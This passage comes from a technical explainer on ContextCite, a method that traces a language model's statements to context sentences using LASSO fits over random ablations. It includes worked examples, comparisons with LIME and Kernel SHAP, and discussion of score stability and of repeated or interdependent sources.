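Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the text with the sentence tokenizer from NLTK, a Python language-processing library. They always set λ to 0.01 and tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations. One of their datasets, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from several short, titled documents. A document's title stays in the prompt unless all of that document's sentences are removed. The title never gets its own score, even if it contains the name that the sentences refer to. A sum of separate weights also can't exactly represent the title's dependence on the whole group of sentences.

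The third step takes nearly all of the compute. Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that it takes 32 times as much as generating the response when n is 32. This estimate seems high, because each run reads only about half of the context and generates no text. The runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. A user can also wait until an answer seems doubtful before running any of them.

### Scoring one statement in a longer response

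A reader usually wants to trace a single claim. If the claim runs from token rᵢ to token rⱼ of the response, the probability in the third step becomes

p(rᵢ, …, rⱼ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

where C is the shortened context and r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ are the earlier part of the response, which stays fixed.

The software package that Cohen-Wang and colleagues released includes an example that uses TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. TinyLlama reads the opening of the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. When asked which processors the researchers used, it answers that they used eight P100 GPUs to train on an English-to-German translation task. To trace only the name of the translation task, the user enters 83 and 129, the character positions where the name begins and ends in the answer. A sentence from the paper that led the model to mention P100s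 then scores only if removing it also makes the name of the task less likely.

Each run of the model gives a probability for every token of the response, so the same 32 runs are enough to score all its statements, whether there is one or ten. For each statement, the software combines the probabilities of that statement's tokens and repeats the fit, which takes little time.

For most statements longer than a few words, the logit in the fourth step is almost the same as the log-probability. The logit equals log p − log(1 − p), and when p is small the second term is close to zero. For example, a statement of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of 0.0115, a log-probability of −4.46 and a logit of −4.45. In the news summaries that Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted, most logits lie between −25 and −250, where the difference is negligible.

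The choice matters for short statements to which the model assigns a probability near 1. With logits, a context sentence can get a noticeable score even though removing it leaves the statement's probability near 1.

Scores also tend to grow with the length of the statement, because every token can add to the change. In examples that Cohen-Wang and colleagues picked at random, the top score was 34.3 for a sentence in a news summary, 1.82 for an answer about a musician and 0.0391 for an answer about an Australian politician's party. Scores are therefore comparable between sources for one statement, but not between statements of different lengths. A score of 0.0391 multiplies the odds of the statement by only 1.04, so no single sentence seems to have had much effect on the answer about the politician.

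### An example with four sentences

Suppose a context has four sentences and the true logit of a statement is

g(v) = −4 + 3v₁ + 3v₂

Only the first two of the four sentences matter. With both in the context, the logit is 2 and the probability is 0.88. With one, the logit is −1 and the probability is 0.27. With neither, the logit is −4 and the probability is 0.02.

Removing the first sentence lowers the probability by 0.61 if the second is present and by 0.25 if the second is absent. The logit falls by 3 in both cases, so a sum of fixed weights can describe the logits exactly but not the probabilities. A linear model fitted directly to the probabilities would give each sentence a weight of about 0.43 and predict an impossible probability of −0.07 for a context with neither sentence.

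Eight ablations are enough to recover the weights if we choose them well:

| Run | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

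This set is balanced because each sentence is present in four runs and each pair of sentences is present together in two. In a balanced set, the least-squares weight of a sentence is the average logit with it minus the average logit without it. The average is 0.5 in runs 5 to 8, which include the first sentence, and −2.5 in runs 1 to 4, which leave it out, so its weight is 3. The second sentence also gets 3. For the third and fourth sentences, the average is −1 with or without the sentence, so both weights are 0. The constant b is −4, since the overall average of −1 has to equal b plus half the sum of the weights.

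These differences of averages show that, apart from the effect of the penalty, a ContextCite score measures the average change in the logit from adding a source to a random selection of the others, typically about half of them. Game theorists call this the Banzhaf value. In this example, leave-one-out and the Shapley value also give 3 for each relevant sentence, because the sources' effects on the logit add up. The three measures can differ when one source's effect depends on which others are present.

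The Antarctic article behaves much like this example. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted its ablations, the logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the McMurdo and Peninsula sentences were present. Removing both sentences changed the logit by nearly the sum of the changes from removing each one alone.

### What the penalty does to the weights

ContextCite uses the LASSO program in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*, the program minimizes

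(1/(2n)) · Σ (y − ŷ)² + α · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)

The sum runs over the n ablations, y is a measured logit, ŷ is the surrogate's prediction, and α is the penalty strength, written as λ in the algorithm. The first term penalizes inaccurate predictions, and the second penalizes large weights.

In a balanced set, we can work out the effect on one weight at a time. The entries for a sentence are half ones and half zeros, which gives them a variance of 1/4. Apart from a constant, the part of the objective that involves w₁ is

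(1/8) · (w₁ − 3)² + α · |w₁|

For a positive weight, the slope is (w₁ − 3)/4 + α, which is zero at w₁ = 3 − 4α. With α at 0.05, the two relevant weights shrink from 3 to 2.8. They would be 2.96 with ContextCite's setting of 0.01, and zero with any α of 0.75 or more. LASSO removes weak sources because any weight that starts between −4α and 4α becomes zero. These figures assume columns of ones and zeros. If a program first rescales each column to a standard deviation of 1, an α of 0.05 shrinks the two weights from 3 to 2.9.

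The constant also changes, rising from −4 to −3.8 when the weights are 2.8. The penalty pulls the extreme predictions toward the average. The surrogate now predicts 1.8 for the full context, where the true logit is 2, and −3.8 for a context with neither relevant sentence, where the true logit is −4. It still correctly predicts −1 when exactly one relevant sentence is present.

### Fitting 98 weights to 32 runs

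In the four-sentence example, the penalty only makes the weights less accurate, since least squares already gave the exact answer. It becomes useful when there are more sources than ablations. For the Antarctic article, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fitted 98 weights and a constant to 32 logits. Infinitely many sets of weights reproduce those logits exactly, and most of them would poorly predict the logit for a new ablation.

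A smaller case shows how LASSO decides between them. Suppose there are three sentences, A, B and C, and only A matters, with a true weight of 6. We have three runs:

- A and B present: logit 2
- A and C present: logit 2
- none present: logit −4

The last run fixes the constant at −4. The other two runs require only that the weights of A and B add up to 6, and that those of A and C do too. Many sets of weights for A, B and C satisfy this, including 6, 0 and 0; 4, 2 and 2; and 0, 6 and 6. Least-squares software commonly picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are 4, 2 and 2. LASSO with a very small penalty picks the weights with the smallest sum of absolute values, which gives almost exactly 6, 0 and 0. If we then test B alone, the least-squares weights predict a logit of −2, while LASSO correctly predicts about −4.

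LASSO gives the correct result here because only one sentence matters. If the true weights had been 4, 2 and 2, it would have credited only A. ContextCite therefore depends on the empirical claim that a typical statement relies on only a few sources.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 examples from a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail articles to summarize and 1,000 from Natural Questions, which contains Google queries to answer from Wikipedia articles. They split each response into sentences, removed each source individually, and counted a source as relevant to a sentence if removing it changed that sentence's probability by a factor of at least two. At most 11 sources were relevant for 95% of the sentences in the summaries, and at most 6 for 95% of those in the answers. The news articles had 32 sentences on average, and the Wikipedia articles had 103.

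This count can miss sources that matter. If an article states a fact twice, removing either sentence alone may change very little, so neither counts as relevant. A factor of two is also a low threshold for a long sentence, whose probability can halve because the model would word it slightly differently. The claim that few sources matter seems safe for these two tasks, though the exact numbers depend on the definition.

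Cohen-Wang and colleagues also compared LASSO with ordinary least squares, fitting each on 32 to 512 ablations and testing it on held-out ones. LASSO predicted the held-out logits better when there were few ablations to fit. Across the two methods, typical errors were roughly 6 to 16 for the summaries and 2 to 5 for the answers. These errors are large in absolute terms, since a logit error of 6 means the odds are off by a factor of 400. They are tolerable for summaries because the logits of a single statement often differ by more than 100 between ablations.

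Theory also helps explain why so few runs can work. If only k of the d sources have any effect and the effects add up, a known result on sparse regression implies that the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to k · log(d). Going from 98 to 980 sentences therefore requires only about 1.5 times as many ablations, while doubling the number of relevant sentences doubles the number of ablations. The result applies because each ablation keeps or removes each source independently, with equal probability. The number 32 comes from the experiments, not from this result.

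To show how well a linear model fits, Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted predicted against actual logits for 16 random examples from each of three datasets, using surrogates fitted to 256 ablations. The median rank correlation was 0.95 for the news summaries, 0.90 for TyDi QA and 0.81 for Natural Questions. They don't say whether the plotted ablations were separate from those used for the fit, so these values may be somewhat too high.

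The two worst cases came from Natural Questions. In one, the correlation was 0.37, and the logits stayed between about −3 and 0, so there was little variation to predict. In the other, the correlation was 0.47, even though the logits ranged from about −100 to −65. The context clearly affected that statement, but the linear model still ranked the ablations poorly. A user therefore can't judge the scores for one particular statement from an average over many examples.

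ContextCite works less well on single words than on sentences. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require reasoning over a paragraph, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that word-level scores predicted the effects of ablations less accurately than sentence-level scores had on other datasets. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words, which makes the weights less sparse, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. They expect word-level scoring to need more ablations.

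### What ContextCite changes in LIME

ContextCite's surrogate predicts the logit of a statement that the model generated, whereas LIME's predicts the probability of a class label. ContextCite also reports its LASSO weights unchanged, while the original LIME of Ribeiro and colleagues ends with a least-squares fit that undoes the LASSO shrinkage.

The methods also draw and weight their ablations differently. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME's standard software does with a text. It draws the number of words to remove uniformly, from one to all of them, and gives each altered copy a weight that depends only on the share t of distinct words removed:

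weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / (2ν²))

The bandwidth ν, which defaults to 0.25, controls how fast the weight falls as more words are removed. A copy missing a tenth of the words has a weight of 0.98, one missing half has 0.50, and one missing nine tenths has 0.02. LIME therefore mostly describes how the classifier reacts to small and moderate changes.

ContextCite gives every ablation the same weight, and its coin tosses nearly always remove about half of the sources. With 98 sentences, it removes between 39 and 59 in about 97% of runs. If LIME used sentences as its units, it would remove fewer than ten in about 9% of runs, while ContextCite would practically never remove so few.

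Removing half the context makes each run more informative. In 32 runs, each of the 98 sentences is absent about 16 times, so the fit can average over many combinations of the other sentences. Leave-one-out would take 99 runs, including one with the full context, and would remove each sentence only once.

With equal weights, the user also doesn't have to choose a bandwidth, ν. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose one, and they show that the choice can even change the sign of a word's weight. In one example, the word "came" had a negative weight with ν near 0.1 and a positive weight with ν above 0.2.

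The objection to this design is that the user's answer came from the full context, which is very different from the ablated contexts used to fit the surrogate. A sentence that matters only when half of the article is missing, perhaps because it repeats something stated better elsewhere, can get a substantial score even though the model didn't need it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this and describe their surrogate as global, meaning that it should hold for ablations of any size. They defend this choice by citing the surrogate's accuracy in their experiments.

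They also tried different weights. Kernel SHAP, the method by which Lundberg and Lee turned LIME into an estimate of Shapley values, weights an ablation that keeps m of d sources by

(d − 1) / (C(d, m) · m · (d − m))

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m sources out of d. With four sentences, an ablation that keeps one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and one that keeps two gets 0.125. As d grows, the weight becomes far more concentrated on contexts that are nearly full or nearly empty. On five datasets, removing the highest-scoring sources lowered the probability of the response more with ContextCite's equal weights than with Kernel SHAP, above all when there were few ablations. That is good evidence for equal weights, because the test removes only one, three or five sentences from the full context, where one might have expected a more local method to win.

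### Checking the fit on new ablations

LASSO returns weights whether or not a linear model describes the response well. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore suggest holding out a few ablations and testing whether the surrogate predicts them. One measure for this is R², the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − ŷ)² / Σ (y − ȳ)²

Here y is a measured logit, ŷ is its prediction, ȳ is the average of the measured logits, and both sums run over the held-out ablations. R² is 1 when every prediction is perfect and 0 when every prediction is the average. It can be negative, because predictions can be worse than always predicting the average (scikit-learn documentation).

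To check the four-sentence surrogate, we take the version with a penalty of 0.05, ĝ(v) = −3.8 + 2.8v₁ + 2.8v₂, and run four ablations that were not among the original eight. A real model also reacts a little to irrelevant deletions, so suppose the measured logits differ somewhat from the formula:

| Sentences kept | Measured logit | Predicted logit | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.16 |
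| 1, 3, 4 | −1.8 | −1.0 | 0.64 |
| 2, 3, 4 | −0.3 | −1.0 | 0.49 |
| 3 | −4.5 | −3.8 | 0.49 |

The squared errors sum to 1.78. The measured logits average −1.3, and their squared distances from that average sum to 18.78, so R² is 1 − 1.78/18.78, or 0.91. If a bad fit had instead assigned the two weights of 2.8 to the third and fourth sentences, its predictions would be −1.0, 1.8, 1.8 and −1.0. The squared errors would then sum to 35.38 and R² would be −0.88, in which case the user should discard the scores.

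Four ablations are enough for an illustration but too few to estimate R² reliably. *SPEX* (2025), which introduced a method for finding interactions between parts of a prompt, computed R² on 10,000 random ablations per example. That many is reasonable for research but not for checking a single answer. Twenty or thirty extra runs would distinguish an R² of 0.9 from 0.2, but not from 0.85.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects for the same purpose, which is less strict because it ignores the size of the effects. A surrogate with weights of 1.5 for the two relevant sentences and a constant of −2.5 would rank the ablations correctly, but its R² on the exact logits for the four ablations above would be only 0.75. The rank correlation is enough to tell which sentences rank highest, but reading a score as the amount by which the logit would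 fall requires R².

R² also measures error relative to how much the logits vary across ablations. If the logits of a long summary have a standard deviation of 35, a typical error of 7 gives an R² of 0.96, but the same error gives 0.23 if the standard deviation is 8.

A low R² is often easy to fix. If R² rises with more ablations, the original number of ablations was too small. The penalty may also be wrong for the statement, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 0.01 throughout. *ProxySPEX* (2025), which looks for interactions with fewer model runs than *SPEX*, sets the penalty for its LASSO baseline by five-fold cross-validation. This method divides the ablations into five groups, fits on four of them with each candidate penalty, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every group has served as the test. It then picks the penalty with the lowest average error, and it needs no extra model runs.

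If neither remedy helps, the sources' effects are probably not additive, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect when several sources contain the same information. A low R² matters less for methods that aren't designed to predict random ablations. *ProxySPEX* notes that SHAP's R² can fall below zero, but Shapley values are designed to divide up the effect of the full context.

Held-out ablations drawn by coin toss have the same weakness as those used for the fit, because they also lack about half of the context. Suppose that 96 of the 98 sentences each add 0.03 to the logit. In a balanced set, a penalty of 0.01 reduces all of these weights to zero. Each random half of the article contains about 48 of these sentences, so the constant absorbs their average effect and the typical error is only about 0.15. With the full context, all 96 contribute and the prediction is too low by 1.44. R² on random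 halves would hardly reflect this error.

A user can test for this by comparing the surrogate's prediction for the full context, which is the constant plus the sum of all the weights, with the actual probability of the response. Measuring that probability takes at most one more run. A few more runs that each remove only one or two of the top-scoring sentences would test the surrogate close to the full context, where the user most needs it to be accurate.

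## How much the scores change between runs and settings

Running ContextCite twice on the same answer will usually give somewhat different scores, because each run draws new random ablations. The scores also depend on the number of ablations, how many sources each one removes, how much the fit favors ablations close to the full context, and how strong the penalty is. Most of the direct evidence on these effects comes from LIME, applied to classifiers much smaller and older than today's language models. This evidence shows how each effect arises, but its numbers don't transfer to ContextCite.

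### New random draws

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) tested how LIME's results vary when only the random sample of altered inputs changes. They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell malignant from benign breast tumors using 30 measurements. They then ran LIME 100 times on the prediction for one tumor, each time using 1,000 new altered copies of the input and recording the five most important features. Three features appeared consistently, while the other two varied from run to run.

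They also took 20 runs and compared the top features of every pair using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. They did the same for two patients using a neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which gives LIME 600 features.

| Features compared | Tumor | Sepsis, patient 1 | Sepsis, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
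| Top 1 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

For the tumor, the same two features were always the top two, but their order differed in 39% of the pairs. The sepsis explanations were far less stable. A typical pair of explanations for patient 1 shared only about two of their five features (sharing two gives an index of 0.25).

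Some of this instability is harmless, because a user loses little if two equally important features swap places. Zhou and colleagues also tested LIME on a formula with five inputs, in which two pairs of inputs had nearly equal effects. The index dropped to about 0.8 where LIME had to pick one input from a nearly equal pair, and was 1 everywhere else.

Their remedy, S-LIME, adds samples until the choice of features is clear. LASSO can build its model by adding one feature at a time, each time the one most correlated with what the model hasn't yet explained. At each step, S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably still beat the runner-up in a new draw. If the test gives a p-value p above the chosen limit α, S-LIME raises the number of samples from n to

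n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

where Z_α and Z_p are the distances from the mean, in standard deviations, that correspond to α and p. With 1,000 samples, a p of 0.20 and a limit of 0.05, n′ is about 3,800. With a p of 0.40, it is about 42,000.

Near-ties can therefore require a very large number of samples, and Zhou and colleagues capped the number at 10,000 for the tumor and 100,000 for sepsis. The index rose to 1 for the tumor's top four features and to at least 0.78 everywhere in the sepsis test. A small classifier can be run that many times, but this is hardly practical for a language model that has to process a long document every time.

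In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) examined how LIME behaves when time limits the number of samples. LIME could process only about 100 altered copies of a dog photograph in 20 seconds, and three runs of that size highlighted noticeably different parts of the image. They also explained each house-price prediction 200 times and measured the agreement between the resulting feature rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was very low with fewer than about 200 samples per explanation and rose quickly as they added more.

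Their method, BayLIME, combines the new samples with a prior estimate of each weight. In the simplest case, with a single feature and every sample counting equally, the result is

combined weight = (m · prior weight + n · new weight) / (m + n)

where n is the number of new samples and m is the number of samples that the prior is worth. If both are 32, the result lies halfway between the two weights, and its random variation is half that of the new weight. Zhao and colleagues took priors from explanations of similar inputs and from other explanation methods.

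BayLIME needs no extra samples, but a wrong prior makes the explanation, in the paper's words, "consistently and robustly bad". This would be a danger in context attribution, where a prior based on shared words, for example, would make the scores more repeatable by favoring sentences that look right, whether or not the model used them.

### The number of samples

The standard LIME software makes 5,000 altered copies by default. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied this number between 1,000 and 7,000 for text classifiers built on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The average similarity to the explanations from the default setting was 82% and 84% on two datasets and 71.5% on the third, a set of film reviews. For the film reviews, small changes in the number of copies produced very different explanations below about 4,000 copies.

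These figures probably reflect both the number of copies and the random draw, because an explanation from 4,000 copies normally uses a different draw from one based on 5,000. Burger and colleagues do not determine what causes the instability. They recommend choosing a large enough number of samples for each dataset, and they found that longer documents needed more. Adding samples requires more model calls, and the gains in stability get smaller as the number grows.

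A ranking can also depend on wording that has no bearing on the question. One algorithm looks for synonyms that alter the explanation while the classifier's prediction stays the same. In a patient's description of symptoms, replacing "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently" moved "joint" from third place to eleventh, though the medical meaning was the same.

### The closeness weights

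The kernel width, or bandwidth, of LIME's closeness weights also affects stability. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) examined this on a curve with one input. With a narrow kernel, LIME's line fitted the curve well near the chosen point, but its slope varied from run to run because a line fitted to points that lie close together tilts easily. Widening the kernel stabilized the slope but worsened the fit.

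OptiLIME lets the user set a target for R², such as 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that reaches it. In Visani and colleagues' example, the search ran LIME 60 times, first with 20 random widths and then with 40 chosen ones. When they applied the method to a model that predicts the risk of death from health records, the two people they examined needed different widths, so a width found for one person may not work for another.

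In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) reduce the number of samples by calculating which inputs would give the most information about the slope and sampling close to those. On the same curve, they explained 11 points 100 times each, using ten samples per explanation. Their average error was lower than LIME's at ten of the 11 points. At the point where LIME did worst, the correlation between the fitted line and the curve rose from 0.39 to 0.96.

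The saving depends on already having a good kernel width. Stadler and colleagues took theirs from OptiLIME, which runs LIME many times. They tested their method on only one input, and they suggest extending it to lists of ones and zeros but don't do so.

For such lists, a balanced set of ablations, like the eight runs in the four-sentence example, is already a designed sample. A fully balanced set needs more runs than sources, so 98 sentences would need at least 99 runs, as many as leave-one-out. With only 32 runs, the imbalance can be reduced but not removed.

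### The penalty

The standard LIME software uses ridge regression for its final fit, with a penalty that grows with the squares of the weights. Visani and colleagues argue that this penalty is harmful. A penalty is useful when measurements contain random error, but LIME's measurements come directly from the classifier and contain none. In their example, the default penalty pulled the slope toward zero. The distortion was worst with narrow kernels, where the copies have so little weight that the penalty outweighs the fitting errors. They recommend removing the penalty, which has no downside when there are many more samples than features.

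ContextCite can't do without the penalty, because it often has more weights than runs and needs the penalty to choose between equally good fits. Even if the language model always returns the same logit for the same context, whatever the linear surrogate leaves out varies from one ablation to the next, so it acts like random error.

LASSO adds some instability of its own. Zhou and colleagues note that it tends to select irrelevant features early, and that this worsens the effect of the random draw. From 32 runs, LASSO can give nonzero weights to at most 32 of the 98 sentences. The strong sentences should get nonzero weights every time, but which weak ones do depends on the draw.

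### The sampling error of a ContextCite score

For ContextCite, we can estimate the effect of the draw directly. In a balanced set of n ablations, a source's least-squares weight is the difference between two average logits, each taken over n/2 runs. Let σ be the residual spread, meaning the standard deviation of the measured logits around the surrogate's predictions. Each average has a variance of σ²/(n/2), or 2σ²/n. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, so

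standard error of a weight = √(2σ²/n + 2σ²/n) = 2σ/√n

With σ = 1, the standard error is 0.35 for 32 ablations, 0.25 for 64 and 0.125 for 256. Halving it takes four times as many ablations. The formula understates the error when there are more sources than ablations, because no set of ablations is then fully balanced, so part of one source's effect can be included in another's weight.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found typical prediction errors between 2 and 5 for answers to questions. If σ was 5 for the Antarctic answer, the standard error of each score with 32 ablations was about 1.8. The top two scores, 58.1 and 33.9, are so far from zero and from each other that a new draw of ablations would be unlikely to change their order. The score of 3.06 for the sentence about dryness is less certain. Before the penalty shrinks the scores, about four of the other 96 sentences would score that high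 by chance even if none mattered. The −1.71 for "Ice shelves" is within one standard error of zero.

The same formula shows how many runs it takes to rank two sources reliably. The standard error of the difference between two weights is √2 times as large, or about 2.8σ/√n. For a true gap δ to equal two of these standard errors, we need

n = 32 · (σ/δ)²

A gap as large as σ takes 32 ablations, a gap half that size takes 128, and a gap of a tenth of σ takes 3,200. Running 3,200 ablations makes little sense, so a user can report sources that close as tied.

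ContextCite's penalty is too weak to remove this kind of noise. In a balanced set, its setting of 0.01 zeroes only weights between −0.04 and 0.04, while the standard error with σ = 1 and 32 runs is 0.35. To remove weights of up to two standard errors, the penalty would have to be about 0.18, which would also shrink every real weight by about 0.7. With 256 runs, a penalty of about 0.06 would be enough, and the shrinkage would be only 0.25.

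### Tests on language models

In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used ContextCite as a baseline and varied the number of ablations. In the first task, the model had to look up the value for a given key in a long list of random pairs, only one of which was relevant. For Natural Questions, they compared the five top-scoring sentences with the passage annotators had marked as the answer. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of chosen sentences that are correct with the share of correct sentences that were chosen. For news summaries, they removed the top sentences and measured the drop in log-probability. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for Llama-3-8B and the second for Mistral-7B.

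| Ablations | Key lookup, accuracy | Natural Questions, F1 | News summaries, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.8%, 80.8% | 0.329 | 0.88, 0.91 |
| 64 | 100%, 100% | 0.405 | 1.38, 1.48 |
| 256 | not tested | 0.412 | not tested |

Eight ablations are clearly too few, partly because two sources can be kept and removed in exactly the same runs, and then no regression can separate their effects. If a coin toss decides whether each source is kept in each run, any two sources match across all eight runs with a probability of 1 in 256. In a context of 98 sentences, a given sentence therefore has a 32% chance of matching at least one other. With 32 runs, the chance is about 2 in 100 million.

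Going from 64 to 256 ablations raised the F1 score by only 0.007, although the standard error should have halved. The most important sentences probably already stood out at 64 ablations. The labels also limit the score, because annotators marked the passage that supports the answer, and the model may have relied on something else.

These are averages over 500 or 1,000 examples, so they don't show whether two runs on the same answer agree. Two runs with 64 ablations could be equally accurate and still rank different sentences fourth and fifth. No published study seems to repeat ContextCite with newly drawn ablations and compare the scores.

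In the closest test, Dehghani and colleagues ran gSMILE on a single prompt ten times, with 64 altered prompts each time. The standard deviation of the word scores was only 0.0046 for GPT-3.5 and higher for the other two models. The prompt had six words and no documents, so the test is weak evidence of how stable the scores would be for a 98-sentence article. But the differences between models suggest that users should check stability again whenever they change the model.

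The scores also depend on the model, so scores computed with one model may not hold for another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) computed leave-one-out scores with eleven models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.45 for these scores and 0.72 for how strongly the models favored one answer over the other. Leave-one-out uses no random ablations, so sampling error can't explain the disagreement.

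### Removing half the context or only a few sentences

More ablations reduce the sampling error, but they don't bring the ablations closer to the prompt the user sent. If a fair coin toss decides whether to remove each of 98 sources, the probability that an ablation removes five or fewer is about 2 × 10⁻²². Repeated runs can therefore produce similar scores that are still wrong about what happens near the full context. Giving more weight to ablations closer to the full context wouldn't help, since there are no nearby ones to favor. The problem is smaller for short contexts. With ten sources, about 5% of the ablations remove two or fewer, and with five retrieved documents, 19% remove one or none.

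The alternative is a biased coin that removes each source with a smaller probability q. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention that datamodels, a similar method for attributing predictions to training examples, uses a fixed removal rate that need not be one half. The standard error then becomes σ/√(n · q · (1 − q)), which equals 2σ/√n when q is one half. For 98 sentences, this gives:

| Chance of removal | Sentences removed on average | Standard error, 32 runs | Runs needed for 0.35σ | Sentences never removed in 32 runs |
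|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 0.35σ | 32 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.44σ | 50 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.59σ | 89 | 3 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.81σ | 168 | 19 |

Removing a fifth of the sentences takes only about 18 more runs than removing half, and leaves the context much more intact. Removing a twentieth takes more than five times as many runs as removing half, because most sentences are present in nearly every run, which provides little information about their effects. This helps explain why equal weights beat Kernel SHAP most clearly when Cohen-Wang and colleagues used few ablations.

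The table uses the same σ for every removal rate, which probably makes the smaller rates look worse than they are. When less of the article changes between runs, the logits should vary less and a linear model should fit them better. If σ fell by more than half, removing a twentieth of the sentences would be nearly as precise as removing half. A user can check whether σ falls that much by measuring the residual spread at both rates.

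Liaw and colleagues stay close to the full prompt by estimating the leave-one-out effects of all its parts at once. Their method also uses random draws, but halving its error takes slightly more than twice as many model calls, compared with four times as many for random ablations. This guarantee holds with 99% probability, provided the model responds smoothly as its attention to parts of the prompt is gradually reduced. The method also needs access to the model's internals.

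### Checking the stability of a result

Because published results can't show how stable the scores are for one particular answer, users have to test this themselves. The following procedure reuses every model run:

1. Decide how many top sources matter for the purpose, for example three, and fix the other settings.
2. Run two batches of 32 ablations with different random seeds, and fit each batch separately.
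3. Compare the top three sources from the two fits. If they share two, the Jaccard index is 2/4, or 0.5. Note whether the disagreement involves the top source or only the last place.
4. Combine the batches, fit all 64 runs together, and bootstrap the weights. This means drawing 64 runs at random from the 64, with repetition allowed, refitting, and repeating the process about 1,000 times. Record how often each source is in the top three and how much its weight varies.
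5. If the top three differ between the batches or change often in the bootstrap, double the number of ablations and compare again. Stop when the ranking stays the same after a doubling, or when only sources with nearly equal weights still change places.
6. Refit the same runs with a penalty half as large and one twice as large. A source that is in the top three at only one setting deserves little confidence.

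Each doubling reuses the earlier runs, so going up to 256 ablations takes 256 language model runs in total. The bootstrap and the refits need no further runs.

With few runs, the bootstrap tends to make the scores look less stable than they are. Drawing 64 runs with replacement from the original 64 gives only about 41 different runs, so each refit has less information than the original fit. LASSO also sets many weights to exactly zero, which makes the spread of a single weight hard to interpret. How often a source ranks in the top three is easier to interpret. A source that ranks there in 98% of the refits is probably stable, while two sources that each rank there about half the time are alternating in the same place, and the user should report both.

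## Repeated and interdependent passages

Running more ablations makes ContextCite's scores more repeatable, but it can't correct errors that come from using a linear surrogate. A linear model assumes that a source shifts the logit by the same amount whichever other sources are present. That assumption fails if two passages state the same fact, or if an answer combines facts from two passages. Statisticians call fitting a model of the wrong form *misspecification*.

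### When either sentence is enough and when both are needed

Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the model needs only one of them to give its answer. The logit of the statement is

g(v) = −4 + 6 · max(v₁, v₂)

Now suppose instead that the answer combines two facts, one from each sentence, so the model needs both:

g(v) = −4 + 6 · v₁v₂

With the full context, the logit is 2 in both cases and the probability of the statement is 0.88. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases. If either sentence is enough, removing one changes nothing, so each scores 0. If the model needs both, removing either one lowers the logit from 2 to −4, so each scores 6.

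A linear fit does not tell them apart. With coin-toss ablations, the four possible contexts are equally likely, and the best linear surrogate makes these predictions:

| Sentences kept | Either is enough: logit | Prediction | Both needed: logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −2.5 | −4 | −5.5 |
| First only | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Second only | 2 | 0.5 | −4 | −2.5 |
| Both | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

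The first sentence's weight is again a difference between two averages. It is 2 − (−1) = 3 if either sentence is enough, and −1 − (−4) = 3 if both are needed. The second sentence also has a weight of 3 in both cases. Every prediction is off by 1.5, so the squared errors sum to 9 in each case. The squared distances of the logits from their average sum to 27, so R² is 1 − 9/27 = 2/3 in both cases.

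The linear fit therefore gives the same scores whether the two sentences repeat each other or the model needs both. The earlier four-sentence example, where the effects added up, also had weights of 3 and 3. A user who learns that the first sentence is false needs to know which case applies. With that sentence deleted, the model would still give the answer if the second sentence repeats it, but not if the model needs both.

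R² is 1 in the additive case and lower in the other two, but it can't distinguish those two from each other. The surrogate's prediction for the full context can, because it is too high (3.5 instead of 2) when the sentences repeat each other and too low (0.5 instead of 2) when they depend on each other.

Changing the removal rate also distinguishes the two cases. If each sentence is removed with probability q, its weight is 6q when either sentence is enough and 6(1 − q) when both are needed. At q = 0.2, the weights are 1.2 and 4.8. As q approaches 0, they approach the leave-one-out scores of 0 and 6. At q = 0.5, both weights are 3.

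### Five copies of one fact

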